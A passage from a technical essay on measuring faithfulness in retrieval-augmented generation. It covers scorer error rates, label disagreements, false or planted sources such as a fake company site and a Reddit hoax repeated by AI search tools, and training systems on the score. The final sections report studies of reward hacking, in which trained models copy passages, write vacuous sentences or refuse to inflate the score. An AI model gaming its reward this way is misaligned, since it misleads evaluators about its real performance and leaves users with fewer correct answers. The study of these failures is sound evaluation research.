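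Thresholds don't carry over well from one dataset to another either. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, the model behind DeepEval's newer faithfulness mode, on 44 benchmarks of AI failures, six of them about unsupported claims. On the median benchmark, Jev gave a failing item a higher probability of failure than a sound one about 89% of the time. But its average probability often didn't match how common failures were, so a cutoff of 0.5 flagged too few items on some benchmarks. Choosing a new cutoff from ten labelled items helped in those cases, but made results slightly worse on the benchmarks with the most reliable labels. Ten items are probably too few to settle on a cutoff. However many items are used to choose it, the evaluator should measure error rates on different ones.

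### How averaging hides errors

Even with a perfect scorer, an average can conceal how many answers contain an error. Suppose a system writes 100 answers with ten claims each, and 100 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported. The average faithfulness is 0.9 in all of these cases:

| Where the unsupported claims are | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|
| Ten answers, all ten claims in each | 10% |
| Spread at random | about 65% |
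| One in every answer | 100% |

In the last case, every answer scores 0.9, and a pass mark of 0.8 would let all of them through.

The obvious remedy is to fail an answer if any of its claims fails, as the FACTS Grounding benchmark does. Small scorer errors then add up. If the scorer wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and these errors are independent, it will reject 40% of answers that contain ten supported claims (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). However, an answer with an unsupported claim also becomes much less likely to pass. If the scorer accepts 20% of unsupported claims, an answer with one unsupported claim and nine supported ones would pass only about 13% of the time. Many of the rejections would be partly or wholly due to the scorer wrongly rejecting a supported claim.

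An error rate per claim and an error rate per answer are therefore different quantities, and a report should specify which one it gives. Belikova and Rykov point out that the method of splitting an answer into claims also matters, because it sets the number of claims to divide by. If an answer about the museum contains an invented closing time, a tool that splits the answer's sentence about the café into four claims instead of one will give a higher score.

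People who label whole answers may also be averaging over the sentences. Benchmarks usually count a summary as faithful only if every sentence is, but often collect a single label for the whole text. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five open models judge the individual sentences in four such datasets. If annotators followed the strict rule, their overall labels should correlate better with the lowest sentence verdict than with the average. The average correlated better for all five models on two datasets, and for three of the five on the others.

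HaluEval provides one of the two clearer results, but it is weak evidence about people because its labels mostly reflect whether ChatGPT had been told to write a hallucination. The other result, from a collection of summaries called AggreFact-Other, is more convincing. In 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful, all five models flagged at least one sentence. An annotator checked 28 of the flagged sentences and found that 22 were unfaithful.

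Labels like these reward lenient scorers. If a summary contains one false sentence but is labeled "faithful", catching the sentence counts as a false rejection, and missing it counts as a correct acceptance.

### When people disagree about the labels

People dispute some labels because they differ over how much outside knowledge a reader may use. In an example from Ding and colleagues, the source says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader who knows that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket will call the summary supported, while a reader who doesn't will find no mention of the Masters in the source.

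Ding and colleagues created a separate category for such sentences, whose claims follow from the source only when combined with outside knowledge. Of the 2,044 sentences they labelled, about 9% were in this category and about 15% were clearly unfaithful. The unsupported rate for the same summaries is therefore about 15% or 24%, depending on whether sentences that need outside knowledge count as unsupported, which many annotation guidelines don't specify.

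They also found mistakes in FaithBench's labels. For example, all of its annotators had accepted a summary that mentioned the 2014 Man Booker Prize, although the passage said only that it was the prize's 46th year.

With the doubtful sentences removed, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% on this dataset. It missed 29% of the unfaithful sentences, while MiniCheck missed 74% and DeepSeek-V3 missed 79%. GPT-5 may have had a small advantage because it was one of five models whose disagreements with the labels prompted the annotators to recheck them.

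Rechecking a dataset's labels often changes them. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older summarisation datasets. Two people then reviewed up to 100 cases per dataset where the models and the original label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on the other. But the reviewers saw an explanation for each model's answer and none for the original label. A well-written explanation may have persuaded them even when the label was right, so these percentages probably overstate how often the labels were wrong.

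Some label errors come from software faults rather than the annotator's judgement. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) compared a GPT-5.5 judge with labels from a customer support team and examined 291 disagreements. In 70 of them, the annotation software had corrupted a currency symbol and the annotator had marked the answer as wrong. In another 40, the judge had correctly noticed that required information was missing and the annotator had not. Altogether, 177 of the disagreements came from annotation problems or from the judge and the annotators applying different criteria.

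These problems can push a measured error rate up or down, so it helps to have two people label each item independently. Whoever settles their disagreements should not see the scorer's verdict. It also helps to calculate the false acceptance rate twice, first counting doubtful cases as supported and then as unsupported. If a scorer looks acceptable under only one of those rules, the team has to decide which rule its users would want.

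### Correlation with human ratings

Many studies report a scorer's correlation with human ratings instead of its error rates. A correlation shows whether higher scores tend to go with higher ratings, but not how many unsupported answers the scorer would accept.

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. A small entailment model scored all 1,800 summaries, and one annotator rated 51 of them from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness. The best of three entailment measures correlated at 0.304 with the annotator's overall ratings. Because the annotator rated only 51 summaries, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.53.

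Unsupported claims were the most common problem, with an average rating of 1.55 out of 3. The correlation for this problem was −0.058, which is effectively zero, so the measure was no use for finding the error that a faithfulness score is supposed to find.

Williams says this happens because a plausible claim that doesn't contradict the record gets a normal entailment score. It shouldn't, because entailment models have a "neutral" category for such claims. A likelier cause is that the model compared each sentence with the whole trial record. The tests of InFusE showed that most faithful sentences score close to zero when the premise is a whole document. The average entailment score here was only 0.16 to 0.25, depending on which model wrote the summaries, so supported and unsupported sentences may have had similarly low scores.

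The study then used the same measure to test a retrieval system. Average entailment rose by 0.0125, with a *p*-value below 0.0001. The increase is statistically significant because of the large number of summaries, but it doesn't show that the new summaries contained fewer unsupported claims.

Similar averages can also hide disagreement on individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tests a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, had people and GPT-5.4 rate how well the retrieved text supported each answer, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average ratings were 1.632 and 1.667. But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on individual answers beyond what chance would produce and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.400. GPT-5.4 rated some answers higher than people did and others lower, and the differences nearly cancelled out. For correctness, GPT-5.4's average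 was 0.2 higher than the human average, and kappa was 0.144.

### When a scorer rejects everything

A scorer can easily achieve a low false acceptance rate by rejecting nearly everything. In Mohammadi's pilot from November 2026, Ragas scored all 20 responses below 1, including the five without an unsupported claim. Counting those scores as rejections gives a false acceptance rate of 0% and a false rejection rate of 100%. Balanced accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as for a scorer that accepts everything.

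Lowering the pass mark would not have helped, because no pass mark separated the five clean responses from the other 15. Mohammadi's own judge prompt, which allows a response to say that the material doesn't cover something, matched his labels on 19 of the 20 responses. He wrote both the prompt and the labels, so the prompt might match another annotator's labels less often.

The pilot also shows how much depends on the judge model. Mohammadi had Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 score the same answers from Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. These were the answers written without an instruction to stay within the reference material. Where the material covered a part of the question, the judges looked for correct answers with an unsupported claim added:

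| Answers written by | Added claims found by Haiku 4.5 | Added claims found by Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 41% |

When Haiku was the judge, it scored itself as handling 10 percentage points more of the question parts correctly than Llama. When Sonnet was the judge, Haiku was 2 points behind Llama, too small a difference to rank the two models. Haiku may have been lenient towards its own answers, but the two models also write differently, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

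Many hard-to-judge claims slightly overstate something in the source. One source said that most programmes require an English test score of 6.5, but the answer said that the required score is 6.5. Mohammadi labelled 30 question parts from answers written under an instruction to stay within the material. Haiku's labels matched his on 20 and Sonnet's on 22. When he reread his disagreements with Haiku, he found that it had missed some overstated claims and that he had flagged some fair paraphrases himself.

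## Checking the source: answers that faithfully repeat a false passage

Even a scorer that never accepts an unsupported claim will pass a false answer if the source passage contains the same false claim, as the museum's old page does. A better model or a stricter threshold would not catch the error, because neither adds any information about the museum.

How much error remains depends on the sources. Let *u* be the share of accepted claims that the passages don't support, *w* the share of those unsupported claims that are false, and *e* the share of supported claims that are false because the passage is wrong:

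$$\text{false share of accepted claims} = u \cdot w + (1-u) \cdot e$$

If *u* is 10%, *w* is 80% and *e* is 5%, then 12.5% of the accepted claims are false. A perfect scorer would reduce *u* to 0, but 5% of the claims it accepted would still be false.

A passage can also mislead without containing a mistake if it is out of date, a joke, or about something else. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) tested a RAG system on 300 questions about AI policy, using a collection of 947 laws, standards and other documents. When a question concerned developments too recent for the collection, the retriever often returned related but outdated documents, and the model could then give a confident, wrong answer based on them. The retriever also sometimes returned passages from the wrong country, because many governments use similar wording.

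A scorer can catch some of the wrong-country errors, because a passage that names Canada doesn't support an answer that names Brazil. But RAG systems usually split documents into short segments, and if a segment refers only to "the Act", the scorer has no country to compare with the one in the answer.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes similar errors in public chatbots. The British fact-checking charity put 22 questions to several of them repeatedly over ten weeks. Some presented outdated information as current, or rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Such errors can come from a page or from the model's parametric knowledge.

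Faithfulness scores do little to reveal these problems. Bal and Puhan conclude that a good prompt can keep answers faithful even when the quality of the retrieved text varies.

### FaithEval: when the false answer counts as right

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, created a benchmark of about 4,900 questions with deliberately faulty passages. It has three tasks:

| Task | Passages | Answer that counts as right |
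|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable (2,400 questions) | A language model removes the evidence for the answer | "Unknown" |
| Inconsistent (1,500) | The original passage, plus an altered copy that supports a different answer | "Conflict" |
| Counterfactual (1,000) | A language model invents evidence for a wrong answer to a school science question | The wrong answer |

One counterfactual question is why a tree branch floats on water. The passage describes wood as magnetic and mentions early shipbuilders who used magnetised wood. A model gets the point for choosing "Wood is magnetic" rather than "Wood is buoyant".

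GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these science questions correctly without a passage. With the false passages, 47.5% of its answers were false answers that matched the passage. Ming and colleagues count those matches as correct and call the change from 96.3% to 47.5% a sharp decline in performance. But up to 52.5% of GPT-4o's answers with the false passages could have been true.

The models gave the intended answer 47.5% of the time, which is a poor result if the test is whether they followed the prompt's instruction to use only the information provided. People who read a sample of the passages found the intended answer 95% of the time. But the intended answers repeat false passages, so the 47.5% is an error rate for someone who wants to know why branches float.

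This matters when developers use the benchmark to show that a system has improved. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for handling conflicts between passages and a model's own knowledge. The method raised Llama 3.1 8B's FaithEval score from 63.3% to 79.8%, which the paper describes as more accurate generation. The same model scored 7.6% without any passage, which suggests that the test used the counterfactual questions. If so, the higher score means that the system gave more wrong answers to school science questions.

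They also found that earlier methods of making models follow passages traded one error for another. Across two methods and two datasets, cases where the model ignored the passage fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, but cases where it took the wrong information from the passage rose by 6.7. (The paper's introduction gives these averages the other way round, but the individual error rates imply this order.)

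In FaithEval's other two tasks, the faithful answer is also the most helpful one. The inconsistent task is especially relevant to source checking, because if two passages give different answers to a question with only one answer, at least one passage is wrong. GPT-4 models reported such conflicts about 89% of the time when prompted to, while the small Phi-3 models averaged 6%. A faithfulness scorer can miss the conflict. In one example, one document names the tiger in *Life of Pi* as Richard Parker and another as William Shakespeare. MiniCheck accepts a sentence if any document supports it, so it should accept either name.

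Asking models to look for conflicts slightly lowered their accuracy on ordinary passages, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

### How false passages change correct answers

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, measured how often passages lead a model to abandon an answer it would otherwise get right. The test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, with three passages for each. The clean passages came from Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the false ones and was instructed to contradict the correct answer in a confident, encyclopaedic tone. The tested models were told to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

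Without passages, GPT-4o answered 74 of the 100 questions correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Yigit-Sert then checked by hand how many of those questions each model still got right:

| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 62% | 58% |
| Two clean, one false | 58% | 52% |
| One clean, two false | 54% | 42% |
| Three false | 43% | 44% |

With three false passages, both models lost more than half of their correct answers. In one example, a model correctly answered that a sword is more useful than a pen in a physical fight, but argued for the pen after reading the false passages. An accurate faithfulness scorer would give the new answer a high score and a low score to a model that kept its original answer.

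Even the clean passages made GPT-4o lose 38% of its correct answers. Yigit-Sert suggests that some of them contained noise or incomplete evidence. Yigit-Sert also rated how confidently each answer was worded, from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite), and reports that GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.607 points higher with three false passages than with clean ones. The average with clean passages was therefore at most 0.393.

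Many of the "wrong" answers with clean passages were therefore probably hedges, perhaps because the passages didn't contain the answer. Most of the wrong answers with false passages were definite statements, so the table may understate how much the false passages increased the number of false claims. The test was small, though, and used two older models and synthetic misinformation.

### Separating trust in good passages from trust in bad ones

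A system that follows every passage will look good on a test with good passages and bad on a test with false ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, measure the two situations separately. They have a model answer each question once without a passage and once with one, then compare both answers with the known correct answer:

| | Correct with the passage | Wrong with the passage |
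|---|---|---|
| **Correct without it** | Either answer will do | The system should keep the model's own answer |
| **Wrong without it** | The system should follow the passage | The system should say it doesn't know |

Context faithfulness (CF) is a system's accuracy on the questions that the model gets right only with the passage. Knowledge faithfulness (KF) is its accuracy on the questions that the model gets right only without the passage. Despite their names, both measure correctness, so they require an answer key. Zhu and colleagues average the two to get their main measure of how well a system handles conflicts.

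These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B on two datasets:

| Method | ConflictBank: accuracy | CF | KF | TriviaQA: accuracy | CF | KF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 23.5% | 0.6% | 100% | 80.8% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Ordinary RAG | 69.4% | 100% | 1.7% | 57.1% | 100% | 4.2% |
| SABER | 80.2% | 97.0% | 88.1% | 85.2% | 66.7% | 98.6% |

The scores of 100% follow from the definitions, and the lowest scores nearly do too. They don't show how often ordinary RAG fails, but they illustrate why neither measure is enough by itself. Ordinary RAG has perfect context faithfulness on both datasets, yet the passages raised accuracy by 46 points on ConflictBank and lowered it by 24 points on TriviaQA. Whether a model should follow the passages depends on how often they correct its answer and how often they introduce an error.

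SABER, Zhu and colleagues' own method, uses the model's internal states to estimate whether each of the two answers is right, then picks one. They trained the estimators on questions with known answers, which supplied the evidence about truth that a comparison with the passage lacks. SABER was not always the most accurate method. On Natural Questions, for example, its accuracy was 52.1%, while a fine-tuned competitor reached 61.2%. Some of its success on ConflictBank could also come from learning to recognize artificially altered passages, which might not help with a real outdated page.

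### When the judge's own knowledge contradicts the source

An LLM judge also has knowledge from its training, so it might mark down a false claim even if the passage supports it. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with GPT-4o-mini and material based on Wikipedia. Each item had an original reference document that supports a true summary and an altered document that supports a false one.

A judge that relied only on the document would recognise the supported summary equally well with the original and altered documents. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases with the original documents and in 3.1% with the altered ones, where the unsupported summary was true. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported summaries was also significantly smaller with the altered documents.

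This is a very weak way to catch false sources. In about 97% of cases, the judge did not score the true summary higher, even though the topics came from Wikipedia, where its knowledge should be relatively good. It would be even less likely to detect a wrong closing time for a small museum. The judge's knowledge can also be older than the source. If it learned the museum's old hours in training and the page has since been updated, it might mark down the correct answer.

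The effect still makes the faithfulness score harder to interpret, because a low score could mean either that the passage doesn't support the claim or that the judge treated the passage as false. The answering model or its prompt needs changing in the first case, but in the second someone needs to check the document. A stronger judge would probably detect more false passages, which could make its faithfulness scores even less clear unless it also followed the instruction to ignore outside knowledge.

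A judge needs some outside knowledge for cases like the Super Bowl example, so removing all of it isn't the solution. It is better to ask separately whether the passage supports the claim and whether the passage itself seems wrong, and to record both answers.

### Two public cases

ProPublica's *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) describes a case in which Google's AI Overview, the generated answer at the top of its search results, relied on a fake website. While investigating the head of a Texas oil refinery startup, reporters found a site for another company he had incorporated, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. According to the site, the company had more than 850 employees and could store 28 million barrels of oil at six hubs around the world. When a reporter searched for an award mentioned on the site, the overview appeared to confirm that the business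 was real by listing it among "recent notable recipients".

A company with that name is legally registered, but ProPublica concluded that everything on the website seemed fictional. A scorer that compared the overview with the site would have found support for the award. The reporters discovered the problem by looking elsewhere, where they found no trace of the executives and saw the Texas phone numbers also listed for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. The domain was only months old and led back to a company that sells an AI website builder. The site's code contained a leftover message about requesting a feature "in your next prompt".

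Google replied that there may be no high-quality information matching uncommon searches like these. This is a fair explanation, but it also means retrieving more pages might not have helped. The refinery startup's lawyer said the company had no connection with the site, and ProPublica could not establish who made the site or why.

In the other case, Reddit users planted the false story on purpose, as an experiment, according to Antipov (2026), *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, a report on a Russian security news site. They claimed that US Vice President JD Vance had bitten President Trump and given him rabies, and AI search tools repeated this as fact. Fake posts, screenshots and an imitation website helped the story get past the tools' filters. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* identifies DuckDuckGo as one of the search engines involved.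 Agreement between several pages is usually some evidence that a claim is true, but not if the same group of people wrote them all.

### How often supported answers are wrong

These cases show that the problem occurs, but not how common it is. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, provides some relevant figures. Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of the *New York Times*. It used 1,609 factual questions with known answers and checked 4,876 claims against the text that Google cited. The overviews gave the right answer 91% of the time. The claims divided as follows:

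| | Supported by the cited text | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| **In overviews with the right answer** | 63% of all claims | 29% |
| **In overviews with a wrong answer** | 4% | 4% |

About half of the claims in the wrong overviews were therefore supported. Some of these could be true details about something else, so we can't conclude that half of the wrong answers came from false pages. Still, support was only a weak sign that the main answer was right. About 94% of supported claims came from overviews with the right answer, compared with about 88% of unsupported claims.

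The two measures can also move in opposite directions. On 158 questions that Oumi tested before and after Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of right answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share of overviews that were both right and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Gemini may have used text that Google didn't cite, so some "unsupported" claims could have had a source Oumi couldn't see. Google objected that the questions are unlike real searches and that some reference answers are wrong.

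Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, studied AI Overviews for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They used an earlier version of Oumi's classifier to check claims against the cited pages, and GPT-4.1 to grade the answers against criteria written by doctors. After correcting for the classifier's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy.

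An overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported its statements. Measurement errors could have hidden a weak relationship, since the classifier matched human coders on only 81 of 100 statements. Still, a reader could not have used the level of support to pick out the more accurate overviews.

The pages cited in the overviews were also somewhat less credible than ordinary search results. They scored lower than the top five results for the same question on four of six standard criteria for health websites, which include naming authors and disclosing conflicts of interest.

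*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports better results, with credible sources and only about one in nine claims unsupported. Differences in the studies' questions and checking methods could explain much of the gap. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common of the 5,380 sources in Oumi's data. Facebook appeared in 7% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, so the type of website alone is a poor guide to whether an answer is true.

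### When the source is the authority

For some questions, the source determines the right answer. If a rental contract requires 60 days' notice, a model that answers "30 days" because most contracts in its training data require 30 is wrong, and a faithfulness score should penalise that answer. The same applies to questions about a company's refund policy or the plot of a novel. Ming and colleagues argue that faithfulness is especially important in personalised applications and in healthcare, finance and law. On this view, FaithEval's strange science passages are a reasonable test of whether a model will follow a document that contradicts what it learned in training, as an unusual contract might.

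Even when a question is only about a document, the system has to retrieve the right version. An answer can match an old contract exactly and still be wrong because the contract has since been amended. Whether an answer is true also depends on how the question is worded. "What notice period is in my contract?" is a question about the document, but the answer to "How much notice do I have to give?" may also depend on the law. If the contract says 60 days but the law overrides it, "60 days" is right for the first question and wrong for the second, although the passage and the faithfulness score are the same.

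People who use a search engine usually ask questions about the world. A parent who searches for what to do after their child bumps their head needs a true answer, which a page with bad advice can't provide. Healthcare is on Ming and colleagues' list, but it includes both questions like the parent's and questions about what a source says, such as when a nurse asks for the hospital's own procedure and needs an answer faithful to it.

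An answer can distinguish what a source says from what is true by using the wording of Rashkin and colleagues' definition, as in "According to its website, the company has more than 850 employees." But attribution only helps readers who then consider whether to trust the source, and Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely check AI Overviews against their sources.

Sources are also much easier to check in some systems than in others. A company with 200 policy pages can have someone review each page, remove old versions and record who is responsible for updates. Its faithfulness score is then much better evidence that the answers are correct. The score can't give the same assurance for a system that searches the open web, because anyone can add a page.

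## What happens when systems are selected or trained on the score

Teams also use faithfulness scores to choose which model to adopt, which of several draft answers to show a user, or which answers to reinforce in training. All of these choices favour whatever raises the score, and copying sentences from the passages is one of the easiest ways to raise it. A system can therefore move up a ranking, or appear to improve in training, without getting better at writing supported sentences of its own.

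### Why copying raises the score

Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words lie in verbatim matches of five or more words with the passages, and as self-written otherwise. Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, so that 1 − ρ is the self-written share. If the passages support a share *s<sub>a</sub>* of the self-written sentences and *s<sub>c</sub>* of the copied ones, the faithfulness score is

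$$R = (1-\rho)\,s_a + \rho\,s_c = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

As long as the passages support copied sentences more often than self-written ones, the score rises with ρ. Some examples:

| | ρ | *s<sub>a</sub>* | *s<sub>c</sub>* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.848 |
| More copying | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.912 |
| Better writing | 0.3 | 0.891 | 0.96 | 0.912 |
| More copying, worse writing | 0.7 | 0.587 | 0.96 | 0.848 |

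The model would have to cut the unsupported share of the sentences it writes itself from 20% to about 11% to raise its score as much as more copying does. If it copied more, that share could rise to 41% before the score fell back to its starting value.

In real models, *s<sub>a</sub>* doesn't stay fixed. If a model replaces its riskiest sentences with copied text, or leaves them out, *s<sub>a</sub>* rises too, even though none of the remaining sentences has improved.

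The scorer's gap between copied and self-written sentences partly reflects a real difference in error rates. Pham and colleagues used human labels for 131,087 sentences from RAGTruth and found errors in 12.2% of the self-written sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones. The error rate fell steadily from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copying to 0.6% in the tenth with the most. A scorer should therefore accept a larger share of copied sentences. But support for those sentences is weak evidence of whether the model can summarise or combine passages reliably, and a false statement copied from the museum's old page is still false.

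### Choosing between systems

Selecting answers by score favours copying even without training. When Pham and colleagues drew eight answers per question from ordinary models and picked the one with the highest score, the copy share rose for every model and dataset. Public rankings have the same weakness. Vectara says in the FAQ for its hallucination leaderboard that a summariser that only copies and pastes would "absolutely" score 100%.

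*Faithful or Extractive* presents a test of whether a summarisation method improves faithfulness by more than extra copying would. The researchers sorted the training examples for a headline-writing task into four groups by the share of each headline's words that appeared in the article, and trained a separate model on each group. None of these models used a technique to improve faithfulness, so they served as controls. Annotators judged each model's output for 200 articles. The share of faithful ratings rose from 71.8% for the model that copied least to 89.2% for the one that copied most.

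The table compares four other systems with these controls. For each system, the last column estimates how a control with the same amount of copying would have done, using linear interpolation between the four controls.

| System | Words found in the article | Faithful ratings | Control with equal copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation (drops training examples the model predicts badly) | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
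| DAE (trains only on words that a checker considers factual) | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss Truncation and DAE both beat ordinary training by at least three percentage points, but neither did better than a control that copied as much. Each fell short of its control by about a point, which is too small a difference to mean much with 200 articles. On a second dataset, DAE did beat the controls.

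The researchers' selector takes one output from each of the four controls, scores them with a checker trained on human labels, and keeps the passing output with the least copying. Its outputs copied less than those from ordinary training and were slightly more faithful, so reducing copying doesn't always make outputs less faithful.

Someone comparing RAG systems can do a simpler version of this by reporting the share of copied text alongside the faithfulness score, or by scoring only the sentences the system wrote itself.

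### An early attempt to train on the score

Training optimises for a score more strongly than selection does, because the model can learn to produce outputs it would rarely have produced before. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained summarisation models using scores from an entailment model. The summarisation model wrote a one-sentence summary of a BBC article, the entailment model estimated the probability that the article supported the summary, and training made high-scoring summaries more likely.

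Roit and colleagues expected that this could lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They therefore added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's word choices drift away from those of the original model. They tested a lighter and a heavier penalty (the lighter one with more random sampling as well). These are the results for the largest model, with human ratings of 100 summaries:

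| | Before | Lighter penalty | Heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the entailment model accepted | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Ratings of "supported" from people | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |

With the lighter penalty, the entailment model's acceptance rate rose by 31 points and the human ratings by 29, so most of the improvement was real. People also found the new summaries more relevant and more concise. But the entailment model was far too lenient both before and after training. It accepted 94.7% of the summaries, while people rejected over 40%. Training could not remove errors that the model failed to detect.

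The summaries copied only slightly longer stretches of text than before, and became safer mainly by containing less. Roit and colleagues looked at 60 cases where the verdict changed during training with the heavier penalty. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something vaguer, such as "returned to Earth" for astronauts who had "landed in Florida". The smallest model went much further, cutting its summaries to half the length of the reference summaries.

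### Training a RAG model on the score

Pham and colleagues experimented with a newer model and longer answers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and a version of MiniCheck scored each one for faithfulness. GRPO then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

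They also tried GRPO with a KL penalty, GRPO with a penalty on the copy share, and DPO, which uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. The results below are for ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. Exact match is the share of the known short answers that appear in the response, so it depends on evidence from outside the passages.

| Training | Faithfulness | Copy share | Words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
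|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Plain GRPO brought the score close to its maximum, but 81% of the resulting answers contained no sentence the model had written itself, compared with 15% before training. Exact match fell by 18 points, partly because ASQA questions often have several right answers and a 14-word response has little room for them. Users would therefore get fewer right answers, though not necessarily more false ones.

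A model can also score well by writing vacuous sentences instead of copying. When Pham and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in the same way, its copy share dropped from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." These sentences are vacuous because the scorer accepts them when given only the question. The model's faithfulness score was 99.8%, but its exact match was 0.5%.

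For Qwen3.5-9B, the KL penalty held copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and more often vacuous, and refusals more than doubled. Pham and colleagues tested only one penalty strength, and they argue that a stronger penalty would just shrink the score gain along with the shortcut. Roit and colleagues' results fit that argument, because their heavier penalty preserved more of the original length but lost more than half of the improvement in human ratings.

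The copy penalty was large enough that a copied sentence should have brought no more reward than a self-written one. The penalty reduced copying, but the model then refused almost two thirds of the questions. One of its refusals was "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question." A scorer given only the question might well accept that sentence, because the question doesn't contain the answer either. The refusals and the vacuous sentences therefore probably overlap a lot. Across all the models and datasets in the study, 47% of the refusals after training with the copy penalty were for questions that the passages at least partly answered.

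The choice of scorer probably affects which shortcut a model learns. In Mohammadi's pilot, Ragas counted refusals as unsupported, so training on its scores would be less likely to encourage refusals.

When Pham and colleagues ran DPO using only pairs of answers with nearly equal copy shares, the copy share still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%. This may be because the scorer favours sentences that stay close to the passages, whether or not they count as copied. In a separate analysis of self-written sentences, it accepted 91% of the third that most resembled a passage sentence and 75% of the third that least resembled one.

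### Giving credit only for self-written sentences

GRPO also treats all the sentences in an answer alike. Suppose answer A has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and answer B has two supported sentences, neither copied, and one unsupported sentence. A scores 1 and B scores 0.67. GRPO makes everything in A more likely, including the copied sentence, and everything in B less likely, including the two supported sentences. B would also have scored 1 if it had left out the unsupported sentence, so the training encourages shorter answers too.

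Pham and colleagues' solution, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes both the reward and the comparison:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question, as in GRPO.
2. Any copied sentence gets a credit of 0.
3. Any vacuous sentence gets a credit of 0.
4. The scorer estimates the probability *p* that the passages support each remaining sentence. If *p* is 0.5 or less, the credit is 0. Otherwise it is 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5, which gives 0.26 for *p* = 0.6, 0.85 for *p* = 0.9 and 1 for *p* = 1.
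5. The training compares each sentence's credit with the average over all the sentences in all eight answers. It makes sentences above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

If the scorer is certain about the good sentences in A and B, the average credit is 0.67. All four good sentences earn more than that, and the copied and unsupported ones earn less.

Pham and colleagues trained four models this way and tested each on five datasets, three of which they had not used in training. A separate judge model, Gemma-4-31B, identified the unsupported self-written sentences, and a version of MiniCheck that played no part in the training counted the supported ones. These are the averages over the five datasets, except for exact match, which is for ASQA only:

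| Model | Unsupported share of self-written sentences | Supported self-written sentences per answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 45.5% → 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 46.2% → 45.7% |
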